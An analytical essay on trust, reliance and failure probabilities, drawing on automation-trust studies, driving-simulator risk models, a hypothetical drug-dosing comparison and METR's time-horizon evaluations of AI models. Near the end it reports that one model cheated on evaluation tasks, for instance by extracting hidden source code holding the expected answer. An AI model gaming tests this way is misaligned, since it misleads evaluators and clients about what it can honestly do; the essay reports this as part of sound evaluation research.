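She also reverses 16 correct answers. Her rate of acceptance matches the adviser's reliability exactly, yet she accepts 16 of the 20 errors and ends up with only 68 right answers. She would have had 80 if she had accepted everything. This table compares her with some other users:

| User | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
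| Accepts everything | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 80 | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| Has some idea when the adviser is wrong | 80 | 6 | 6 | 88 |
| Always knows when the adviser is wrong | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last three users all accept 80 answers, so a researcher who recorded only how often they accepted advice could not tell them apart. She would need to record their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. The random user accepts 80 per cent of both, while the user with some idea accepts 92.5 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and Visser and colleagues call the opposite mistake, rejecting right answers, disuse.

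Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a program can be useful even if it is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, as long as its mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if a credit-scoring program does well on some groups of applicants and badly on others, a loan officer who knows which groups those are can use it sensibly. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones, not on its general accuracy.

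Whether to rely on an adviser also depends on the stakes, as it did for Coleman's banker. If accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, a user who cannot tell which is which may do best to ignore the adviser, however well calibrated her trust is.

### Errors that people see and errors that they ignore

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues ran three studies, published in 2003, in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of a computer aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

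*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports the same effect. People rated an adviser as less trustworthy when the adviser's work contained errors, and said they were less likely to use the adviser again. Errors accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in general trust and 15 per cent of the variation in willingness to return, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment. But people reported their willingness to return on a questionnaire, and they may behave differently when they next need advice.

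In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead each of 26 people to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. When a fire alarm went off a few minutes later in the building, which the researchers had filled with artificial smoke, all 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

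The students lost confidence in an aid that was better than they thought, while the people in the smoke followed a robot that had given them reason to doubt it. This may be because the students could always rely on their own eyes instead, whereas someone in a smoky corridor has little time to think and may assume that whoever put an emergency robot there knew what they were doing. Following the robot is certainly reliance, but it is less clear whether it is trust, because the researchers gave people very little opportunity to be willing or unwilling.

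### Advice from AI systems

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked facts with an AI system. Some participants saw an explanation of its verdict, some saw an explanation of why it was uncertain, and others saw no explanation. All of them could consult the underlying evidence. Across all participants, trust correlated with agreement with the AI's advice at 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. Trust correlated more weakly with use of the explanations, at 0.26.

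Trust and agreement were negatively correlated within the groups, which counts against the view that trust guides reliance, even though this result looks like moderate support for it. The correlation was −0.35 both among people who saw the uncertainty explanation and among those who saw no explanation. It was −0.17 among those who saw the verdict explanation, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

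The correlation between trust and agreement can be positive overall but negative within each group if some groups have both higher trust and higher agreement than others, and these differences outweigh those within the groups. Here the differences between groups would have to be very large. If there were three groups of equal size, and trust and agreement varied to the same extent, differences between the groups would have to account for more than half of all the variation in both. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the 0.425 correlation until somebody has explained the discrepancy.

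The participants' comments are easier to interpret. One said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", and some who saw the reasons for the AI's uncertainty used them to decide when to trust it less. Unlike the random user in the example, these people looked for signs that a particular answer might be wrong.

Explanations do not always help in this way. Visser and colleagues found mixed results in studies of whether explanations increase trust, and they think many researchers have pursued the wrong goal. A good explanation can help a user recognise a correct answer, but it can also help her notice a bad one, which lowers her trust. A researcher who counts only increases in trust would record that drop as a failure.

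*Adjust for Trust* starts from the premise that users with low trust in an assistant tend to disregard its correct advice, while users with high trust tend to accept its wrong advice. The researchers therefore had the assistant argue for its answer when a user's trust was low and against it when the user's trust was high. They tested this with members of the public answering science questions and with doctors making diagnoses. It reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved decision accuracy by up to 20 per cent.

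In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The very experienced group was much better at rejecting bad advice, but still got more than half of those images wrong.

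### Drivers and silent failures

A driver in a Level 3 car has to notice a failure within seconds, perhaps without any warning. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 72 volunteers in a driving simulator and analysed the results of 50, excluding sessions in which the simulation went wrong. Each person took four drives of about five minutes. The car first drove itself at a safe distance of more than seven seconds behind the vehicle ahead. At some point between the second and fourth minutes, the researchers cut the gap to 3.5 seconds, so that the car was tailgating. In half the drives, the driver received a message to brake when a collision was less than five seconds away, while in the rest the automation failed without warning.

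After each drive, participants rated how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy they thought it was. On a scale up to 7, the three ratings averaged 4.66 with a warning and 3.90 without one. Heavy traffic lowered the average from 4.96 to 4.35 with a warning but made no difference without one.

The car tailgated in every drive, so a count of driving faults would have been the same throughout. Participants still had good reason to rate the car higher when it warned them, because a failure is less dangerous if the driver knows about it.

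Their opinion of automated cars in general changed much more. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 per cent before the drives to 28 per cent afterwards, and the share who thought automation safer than manual driving fell from 58 to 24 per cent. These questions were about all automated cars, but the participants had seen one simulated car, which researchers had set up to fail on every trip. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked specificity. Public opinion of driverless cars can change in a similar way after a crash.

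The experiment had no group whose car worked properly, so some of the decline in trust may have come from using a fairly basic simulator rather than from the silent failures. Correa-Jullian and colleagues report only the questionnaire results and plan to analyse reaction times and crashes later, so we don't yet know whether drivers who had lost trust were quicker to brake.

### Overtrust in a risk calculation

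Correa-Jullian and colleagues want to include trust in the probabilistic models that engineers use to estimate risk. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) have already built such a model, in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*. They showed 30 people clips of a simulated car approaching a hazard, such as a broken-down vehicle. Each clip stopped before the outcome, and viewers had six seconds to press a button for trust or distrust. The viewers then saw whether the car had succeeded. They made 7,200 of these decisions in total, in blocks where the car succeeded in 90, 70 or 50 per cent of trials, without being told which rate applied.

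Ding and colleagues treat each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. A viewer starts at a point z between 0 and a, and the evidence moves her up or down at an average rate v, with random variation. If she reaches a she trusts the car, and if she reaches 0 she doesn't. Given enough time, the probability that she decides to trust it is

P(trust) = (1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va))

They multiply this by the car's failure probability. With R as the car's reliability,

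overtrust = P(trust) × (1 − R)

undertrust = P(distrust) × R

In the scenario of middling difficulty, with a reliability of 0.7, the model gives a 0.791 probability of trust. Overtrust is then 0.791 × 0.3, or 0.237, and undertrust is 0.209 × 0.7, or 0.146. Their published values of v, z and a for the same scenario allow the same calculation at the other reliabilities:

| Car's reliability | Probability of trust | Trusted, and the car failed | Distrusted, and the car succeeded |
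|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Some of the clearest evidence that reliance can follow reliability comes from people who weren't told how often a car worked. They trusted it about half the time when it worked half the time, and nearly always when it worked nine times in ten.

The multiplication, however, is the same as for the user who accepts advice at random. It assumes that a viewer who trusts the car is as likely to be watching a failure as one who doesn't. Ding and colleagues defend this assumption for their experiment, where they had fixed the outcomes in advance. On a real road, a driver may see the hazard that is about to make the automation fail, in which case the product overstates the risk. She may also stop paying attention on a monotonous stretch where the automation performs badly. The product then understates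 the risk, much as assuming independence understates the risk that two control channels with a shared fault will both fail.

"Overtrust" is also a misleading name for what the model counts. Participants gained 10 points for trusting a car that succeeded and lost 10 for trusting one that failed. Distrust earned them 5 points if the car failed and nothing if it succeeded. A viewer who cannot tell the clips apart should therefore trust the car if

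10R − 10(1 − R) > 5(1 − R), which gives R > 0.6

When the car's reliability is 0.7, the viewer does best by trusting it every time, which earns an average of 4 points a clip. The actual mixture of decisions would earn about 3.5. But always trusting the car would raise the model's overtrust figure from 0.237 to 0.3, because the model counts every failure of a trusted car as overtrust, even when trusting it was a good bet. The figure is still useful to a safety engineer, who needs to know how often a failure will go uncorrected, but it should not be read as a measure of how foolish drivers are.

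The experiment also simplified the driver's job. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that pressing a button after a video is much easier than watching a road for an hour and taking the wheel in time.

### Whether engineers should design for trust at all

In *Trust is Not a Virtue* (2022), the human factors engineer Matthew Bolton argues that trust is too imprecise a concept to measure or design for. He thinks engineers should work on reliability, transparency and usability instead.

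Studies differ in what they call trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations as *Show me the evidence*, including the 0.425, based on the same participants' answers. But it describes the questionnaire as measuring "subjective reliance", while the earlier paper called it trust. Correa-Jullian and colleagues include how well people understood the system in their trust score, although someone can understand a machine perfectly and not trust it for that reason. An engineer who wanted to raise "trust" would find different advice in each of these papers.

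Other researchers reply that trust, however vague, predicts what people do. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which people worked with an alarm system that gave a green cue when it found nothing wrong. Those who trusted the system more after training tended to rely more on the green cues later, with a correlation of 0.31. The researchers measured trust before the main task, so participants could not simply have been describing how they had behaved in it. Trust did not predict how people responded to the alarms themselves, and confidence in their own judgement did not predict either response.

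A correlation of 0.31 is real but modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the more trusting half of the group has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the more reliant half, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. That is little help in predicting what a particular operator will do. *Adjust for Trust* makes a better case against Bolton, because it shows that even a rough measure of trust can be good enough to improve decisions. Its researchers used reports of trust to decide when to give people an argument for the advice and when to give them one against it, and people made better decisions as a result.

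Bolton is more convincing about what engineers should aim for. High trust ratings are not an achievement in themselves, and where researchers can observe which errors people accept, they learn more from that than from a questionnaire. But his alternatives do not remove the need to study how people respond, because people behave differently when a system becomes more reliable. In Ding and colleagues' middle scenario, viewers trusted the car in about half of its failures when its reliability was 0.5, but would trust it in 98 per cent of them at a reliability of 0.9. The more reliable car is still much safer, since the share of trips on which it fails unchallenged drops from 0.26 to 0.10. However, an engineer who assumed that drivers would still catch half the failures would have predicted a drop to 0.05.

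## The argument that a low failure probability does not settle whether to rely

An engineer who knows how often a car fails, and how often its driver will miss the failure, is using two numbers, and the second is about people. Somebody may still think that the first number would be enough if it were low enough. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. A failure probability is an average over a population of uses, under stated conditions.
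2. A decision to rely on a system concerns one use, with its own stakes and its own fallback if the system fails.
3. Two systems can have the same failure probability although their failures differ in how severe they are, whom they fall on, how easily anyone detects them and whether anyone can undo them.
4. Two equal estimates can rest on very unequal evidence.
5. Relying on a system also raises the questions of who answers for a failure and whether the people who would bear it agreed to do so.
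6. Any of these differences can make it reasonable to rely on one system but not on another with the same failure probability.
7. Therefore, a low failure probability does not by itself settle whether to rely on a system.

One pair of cases with the same low failure probability but different right decisions is enough to show that the probability does not settle whether to rely on a system. A critic has to show either that the other differences between such cases never affect the decision or that a better set of numbers can represent them all.

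### Two programs that are wrong one time in a hundred

Suppose a hospital wants a program to calculate drug doses, which its pharmacists now do by hand. It tries two programs on the records of the same 10,000 patients, and each gets 100 doses wrong. Each program also flags some doses as doubtful, and a pharmacist recalculates those, we assume always correctly.

The first program, Scatter, makes its mistakes throughout the hospital and flags 90 of them. The second, Cluster, makes all 100 of its mistakes among 500 patients with kidney disease and flags only ten of them.

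| | Scatter | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong doses that no flag catches | 10 | 90 |
| Error rate for kidney patients | about 1% | 20% |
| Error rate for everyone else | about 1% | none found |
| Chance that a kidney patient gets an uncaught wrong dose | about 0.1% | 18% |

Both programs have a failure probability of 1 per cent. With Cluster, however, 500 patients face a one in five chance of a wrong dose, and the other 9,500 face almost none. The 1 per cent is correct as an average, but a doctor treating one patient needs to know which group that patient belongs to.

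The flags are useful only if there are few of them. A program that flagged 9,000 doses at random would also catch about 90 of its 100 mistakes, but it would save the pharmacists hardly any work. So suppose that each program flags 300 doses in all.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same criticism of the usual tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking flights or searching the web. An average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They propose running each task several times and scoring the consistency of the outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 80 tasks in 100 and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one with an 80 per cent chance of success on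 every task scores 0.36, given enough runs.

They also measured whether an agent stated higher confidence when it had succeeded than when it had failed, which a good flag requires. Across 15 models, this ability had generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks, but on a set of research tasks it had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. A lower error rate therefore does not guarantee better flags.

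Concentrated errors can even help someone who knows the pattern, as they did the loan officer with the credit-scoring program. If pharmacists keep calculating kidney patients' doses by hand, then judging by the trial, none of Cluster's mistakes will get through, but ten of Scatter's still will.

The figures so far don't account for how much harm each wrong dose does. Suppose Scatter's ten uncaught mistakes are large overdoses of an injection that acts within a minute, while Cluster's 90 are slightly weak tablets that a doctor can correct at the next visit. A hospital could reasonably prefer Cluster even without knowing about the kidney patients. Multiplying frequency by severity helps, but different risks can still get the same score. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score gives a serious violation a weight of 1 and a minor one 0.25, so an agent that commits a serious violation in 1 per cent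 of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent. They leave this score out of their overall average because averaging could conceal rare catastrophes.

The fallback matters as much as the errors. If no pharmacist is on duty at night to act on the flags, Scatter loses its advantage over Cluster. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

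Stakes also vary between users. Nickel and Vaesen use a standard example from the theory of knowledge. Two neighbours wonder whether their bank will be open on Saturday, and both remember a recent Saturday visit. One has an errand that could wait a week, while the other will lose his home unless he pays in a cheque before Monday. Many philosophers would say that the first neighbour knows the bank will be open and the second does not, although their evidence is the same. Nickel and Vaesen warn that this intuition is disputed. But whether or not the second neighbour "knows", he has good reason to go on Friday, because he has more to lose and so needs a higher probability that the bank will be open to justify waiting until Saturday.

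### One error in 100, and 100 in 10,000

Suppose a third company offers a program that got one dose wrong in a trial of 100. Its measured error rate is also 1 per cent. By the usual exact method, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are

1 in 100: from 0.03 to 5.4 per cent

100 in 10,000: from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent

If the hospital can tolerate an error rate of 2 per cent, only the long trial is reassuring. A program with a true error rate of 4 per cent would make at most one mistake in about 9 per cent of trials of 100.

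An interval of this kind reflects the number of cases but not how relevant they are. If Cluster's makers had tested it at a clinic with no kidney patients, they might have recorded no errors in 10,000 cases. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent. This would be the best result of any trial so far, but the hospital would learn nothing from it about the 500 patients in danger.

Terje Aven, who studies risk at the University of Stavanger, has worked for years on how to report this other kind of weakness. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, write a probability as P(A|K), where A is the event and K is the background knowledge behind the estimate. Two assessments can then agree exactly,

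P(A|K₁) = P(A|K₂)

even though K₁ includes plentiful data and well-tested models, while K₂ consists largely of assumptions. They want analysts to report K together with the probability.

Their scheme grades the knowledge K as weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, the experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomena well enough to predict them. K is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, the experts broadly agree, and the models are known to predict accurately. Anything in between is medium.

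The analyst then asks how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. In one example, the risk analysis of a process plant assumes that leaking gas will ignite at once. The analyst can test this by calculating the expected number of deaths if the gas ignites after 30 seconds and judging how likely such a delay is. An assumption is critical if the support for it is weak and a departure from it would greatly increase the risk.

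This test separates Scatter from Cluster even when their trials are equally large. Both error rates assume that next year's patients will resemble last year's. If the hospital opens a kidney unit and the number of kidney patients rises from 500 to 2,000 in every 10,000, Scatter should still make about 100 mistakes, while Cluster should make about 400. If Cluster still flags one in ten of its mistakes, about 360 will reach patients.

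The grades are crude, because a single dispute among experts makes knowledge weak, just as a complete lack of data does. In the food safety slides *representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven calls food safe if the probabilities of harm are "sufficiently small" and the supporting knowledge is "sufficiently strong". This makes the two requirements clear, but somebody still has to decide what is sufficient for each.

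### The reply from a fuller model

Someone who defends numerical risk estimates can accept almost all of this and still object that no competent analyst would choose a dosing program from one error rate. An analyst would estimate separate rates for different groups of patients, include the flags and the severity of each mistake, and put a probability distribution over the error rate itself. On this view, the argument refutes only the use of a single error rate.

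Let a pharmacist's calculation cost one unit and an uncaught wrong dose 50 units. The hospital's options are then as follows:

| Arrangement | Calculations by hand | Uncaught wrong doses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dose by hand | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Cluster | 300 | 90 | 4,800 |
| Scatter | 300 | 10 | 800 |
| Cluster, with kidney patients' doses by hand | 500 | 0 | 500 |

In the last arrangement, the hospital ignores flags on other patients' doses because the trial found no mistakes in those doses. The model distinguishes between two programs with the same error rate and shows the value of knowing Cluster's pattern.

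It can also include unequal evidence. If every error rate seemed equally plausible before the trials, one error in 100 trials leaves about a 19 per cent chance that the true rate is above 3 per cent, while 100 errors in 10,000 leave practically none. A hospital that could postpone its choice would therefore have good reason to test the third program further, but little reason to retest the others under the same conditions.

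A fuller model also does not have to recommend the option with the lowest expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that minimising expected deaths rules out a common kind of caution, the preference for a one in 1,000 chance of one death (0.001 expected deaths) over a one in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths (0.0005 expected deaths). An analyst can instead use a decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

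Some statisticians go further and hold that "probability is perfect". They admit that people find it hard to state their probabilities precisely, but they blame poor measurement methods and want to improve them. Flage and colleagues reply that this view is most plausible when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision. A pharmacist who analyses Cluster for her own use knows how much she had to guess. If she gives the hospital's managers only "1 per cent", they don't know how she reached that figure.

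Giving the managers a range instead of a single number doesn't necessarily make the estimate less arbitrary. Flage and colleagues observe that an analyst who finds it arbitrary to assign an event a probability of 0.3 may find a range of 0.2 to 0.5 just as arbitrary, and she then has two numbers to justify. When knowledge is weak, they recommend keeping the exact probability and describing in words what supports it.

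Even so, the reply that the hospital could use a fuller model defeats much of the argument. Differences in severity, concentration, detection and sample size are reasons to use more numbers, but they don't show that the hospital needs anything else. Bolton, who would rather work on reliability than on trust, could accept the two programs as a lesson in measuring reliability properly. The argument works only if relying on a system depends on something that more measurement would not supply.

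### Relying on the people who made the model

Whoever found Cluster's pattern must have thought of sorting the mistakes by kidney function. If the records contain 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are more than a million possible combinations, over a hundred for every patient in the trial. Most combinations would match no patients, and some of the rest would show a high error rate by chance. The analyst needs medical knowledge to tell which groups matter, and the hospital has to rely on her having it. More generally, every model depends on the people who recorded its data, chose its assumptions and put them together.

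A prediction can depend heavily on the analyst who makes it. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*, a page from a British committee on modelling airborne releases, describes an exercise in which 21 independent groups modelled escapes of ammonia. The organisers compared the groups' 27 sets of results with measurements from old field trials. At a given distance downwind, the predicted concentrations could spread over one or two powers of ten around the measured value. Groups that used the same model usually got different predictions. With suitable inputs, though, most of the models agreed with the measurements well enough to meet the usual standards. With the measurements, the organisers could also tell whose prediction was closest.

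Regulators often have no such measurement when they must decide. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) examines how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new civil aircraft designs. The FAA delegates much of the technical assessment to the manufacturers. Downer argues that this is unavoidable because people who work closely with the technology have practical knowledge that an outside regulator lacks. The regulator therefore ends up assessing whether those people are trustworthy instead of the whole technology.

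A defender can treat doubt about the analyst as one more probability, as the poker player did with the stacked deck. A manager might think there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case half of all doses would be wrong and go uncaught. Her probability of an uncaught wrong dose from Scatter would then rise from 0.1 to about 0.6 per cent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued more generally in a talk that experts often overlook that, for everyone else, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) concludes that distrusting experts is not necessarily irrational, since experts have been wrong before.

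The manager's 1 per cent is also an estimate, and she has no record of anyone's failures to calculate it from. She may ask a second analyst to check the first, but then she relies on the second, and no further model would account for every reason to doubt it.

This reply undermines the claim that the source of an estimate doesn't matter to someone who knows the probabilities and the stakes. The claim may be true of someone who *knows* the probability, but the manager has only a report of it, so it matters to her who wrote the report and how.

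The kind of fault she finds also matters. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, adopts a model from management research that divides trustworthiness into competence and integrity, and cites findings that people judge competence within one field but integrity across many. This distinction makes sense for the hospital. If Cluster's makers miscounted the kidney patients, one figure is wrong, but if they noticed the pattern and hid it, the hospital has reason to doubt every figure they supplied.

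But the regress gives trust no advantage over calculation. To judge whether an analyst is competent and honest, the manager also needs evidence, such as references or earlier predictions that came true, and she must rely on other people for it. She can stop asking when none of her remaining serious doubts would change her decision. She may also rely on the analyst without trusting them in any rich sense, for example only because an auditor will repeat the calculation.

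Engineers can also protect people from some of a model's mistakes without deciding whom to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a safety factor, such as building a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest expected load. This guards against dangers that nobody has listed as well as those with a known probability. The hospital could similarly use pumps that cannot deliver more than a safe maximum, which would stop a large overdose whatever its cause.

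### Risks that people take and risks that others impose

Hansson also objects to weighing total risks against total benefits. In his example, a polluting factory may bring Sweden more economic benefit than harm, while the people who live next to it bear the whole health risk and receive only a small share of the benefit. He says that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and that risks do not simply exist. To justify exposing "Ms Smith" to a risk, one has to give reasons for accepting that *she* is exposed to it, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

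Cluster's overall gain hides a loss to some patients. Compared with calculating every dose by hand, it saves 9,700 calculations and causes 4,500 units of harm, so the overall gain is 5,200. If all 10,000 patients share the savings equally, each gains 0.97 units, but each of the 500 kidney patients also has an expected loss of 0.18 × 50, or 9 units. The other 9,500 patients benefit at the expense of these 500, whom nobody has asked.

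Under the fuller model, pharmacists would have calculated the kidney patients' doses and avoided this, but only because the calculations took little work. If Scatter were no longer on sale and each kidney patient's dose took as long to calculate as 12 ordinary ones, calculating all 500 would take nearly 6,000 units of work and prevent 4,500 units of harm. Under the model, those doses would then be left to Cluster.

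*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes that, instead of starting with totals, the analyst first identify who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, and then look for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. The kidney patients are exposed but have almost no share in the decision, while the managers decide and benefit without being exposed to a wrong dose. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) discusses Hansson's approach in healthcare, where many practices expose patients to risk. The approach considers whether risks are fairly distributed, whether people accept them and how far people can influence them.

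Whether people have accepted a risk depends on what they have been told. Cluster is 99 per cent accurate overall, but a kidney patient has a one in five chance of getting a wrong dose from it. A kidney patient who agrees to use the program after hearing only that it is "99 per cent accurate" has not agreed to that risk.

If everyone had an absolute right not to be exposed to risk without consent, ordinary life would be impossible. Driving through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident dies, so any resident could forbid it. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. One reply is that a risk violates rights only above a certain threshold, and another is that people may impose risks if they compensate those exposed. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with both replies and concludes that the right seems untenable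 without an adequate account of where the threshold lies.

Hansson's own position is more flexible. People have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but others may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to drive. Scatter meets this condition, since each patient gains 0.97 units for an expected loss of 0.05. Cluster does not meet it for kidney patients unless a pharmacist calculates their doses. Applying Hansson's condition therefore requires probabilities for separate groups, which makes good measurement more important.

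A defender could add this to the model too, as a rule that no group may be left worse off without its agreement, and the model would then reject Cluster as it stands. But that rule would not come from the trial. A count of signed consent forms would not show whether the hospital needed the patients' consent, or whether a patient with no other hospital to go to really gave it. Nor can responsibility be read from an insurer's estimate of compensation costs, which does not show whether the makers, the managers or the pharmacist should have noticed the pattern.

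Hansson is therefore right that measured frequencies, severities and benefits don't settle whether to expose *other people* to a system. His objection has much less force when someone decides only for herself. A patient who knows Cluster's figures and chooses it because she cannot wait for a pharmacist has consented to the risk, though she may still want to know who would answer for a mistake.

### What trust cannot replace

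Reliability is still important. In Devitt's example, a sailor can trust a ship's compass if she can rely on it to point north, and she has reason to doubt it if she lands on the wrong shore. Devitt says the traditional view in philosophy is that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues regard good reliability scores as a condition an agent should meet, but warn against treating them as enough to justify deploying it.

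A dosing program might get 2,000 doses in 10,000 wrong even though its makers publish every mistake, compensate every injured patient and explain the risk to everyone beforehand. Those practices would not correct any of the wrong doses. A hospital might still use the program in an emergency if the only alternative was a tired doctor who got 4,000 in 10,000 wrong, but it would need both figures to know that the program was the better choice.

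A maker's honesty affects how far the hospital should believe a reported error rate, but it doesn't change the actual rate. If Cluster's makers are known to be careful and truthful, and they report that the program gets one dose in five wrong for kidney patients, those patients have a better reason to refuse it than if a rival had reported the same figure.

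## AI systems and the assumptions behind a failure probability

Scatter and Cluster were easy to test, because a dose is either right or wrong and neither program changed during its trial. Many current AI systems are harder to test. A language model acquires its behaviour through training rather than from rules that someone wrote out, and an agent built on it may take hundreds of steps that no engineer planned.

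Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability yet applies to AI agents. It requires a clear notion of failure, a known pattern of use and stated operating conditions, and they think all three are ill-defined for agents. They measure agents anyway, just as software engineers counted defects before they had a theory of defects. Testers also usually assume that one failure does not cause another, and that a system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

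### What counts as a failure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and the time they take measures how hard each task is. The model then attempts each task six times. Its 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed in half its attempts.

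In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
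|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Repeating the tasks would not settle which figure to use, because the figures measure different things. A client who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but the resulting figure of 11.3 hours combines tasks the model could not do with tasks it might have done honestly if it had not found a shortcut.

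A test can also count good work as failure. Earlier researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a simulated customer-service test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Even with a correct key, checking only the result can miss a failure. In one of their examples, an agent changes a booking for the right customer but skips the identity check. The customer gets what she asked for, but an impostor could have had the booking changed in the same way.

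### How reliable a 16-hour horizon is

In May 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, but its 80 per cent horizon at only about 3 hours. Both come from one fitted curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is exactly 16 hours and the curve passes through 80 per cent at 3 hours, b is about 0.83. The same curve does not reach 99 per cent until tasks are as short as 4 minutes. A manager who needs that standard and reads "16 hours" as the amount of work she can hand over unchecked would be badly misled.

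METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Estimating one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible, no model can pass more than 99 per cent of the tasks.

The 4-minute figure is doubtful for another reason. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than shorter ones. Where success depends so little on task length, a small change in the data could move the 99 per cent point from one end of the range to the other. The 4-minute calculation shows how sharply the horizon can shrink as the standard rises, but not a dependable figure for short tasks.

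A model's results also depend on the software around it. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their two sets of tasks with only one set-up, and warn that another could give quite different results. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of puzzles with a standard set-up and 95 per cent with one that uses its maker's features. The standard set-up allows a fairer comparison between companies' models, but a customer who will use the maker's features may learn more from the other score, provided her work resembles the puzzles.

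### Test cases, real work and changing versions

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually check the answers. In most office work, though, an employee knows the history of a project and often has to judge for herself whether the result is good enough. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

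In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He says that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because the companies and METR measure success differently. Still, testers who want a failure probability for real work should sample real work, and Naam's data are closer to such a sample than a benchmark is.

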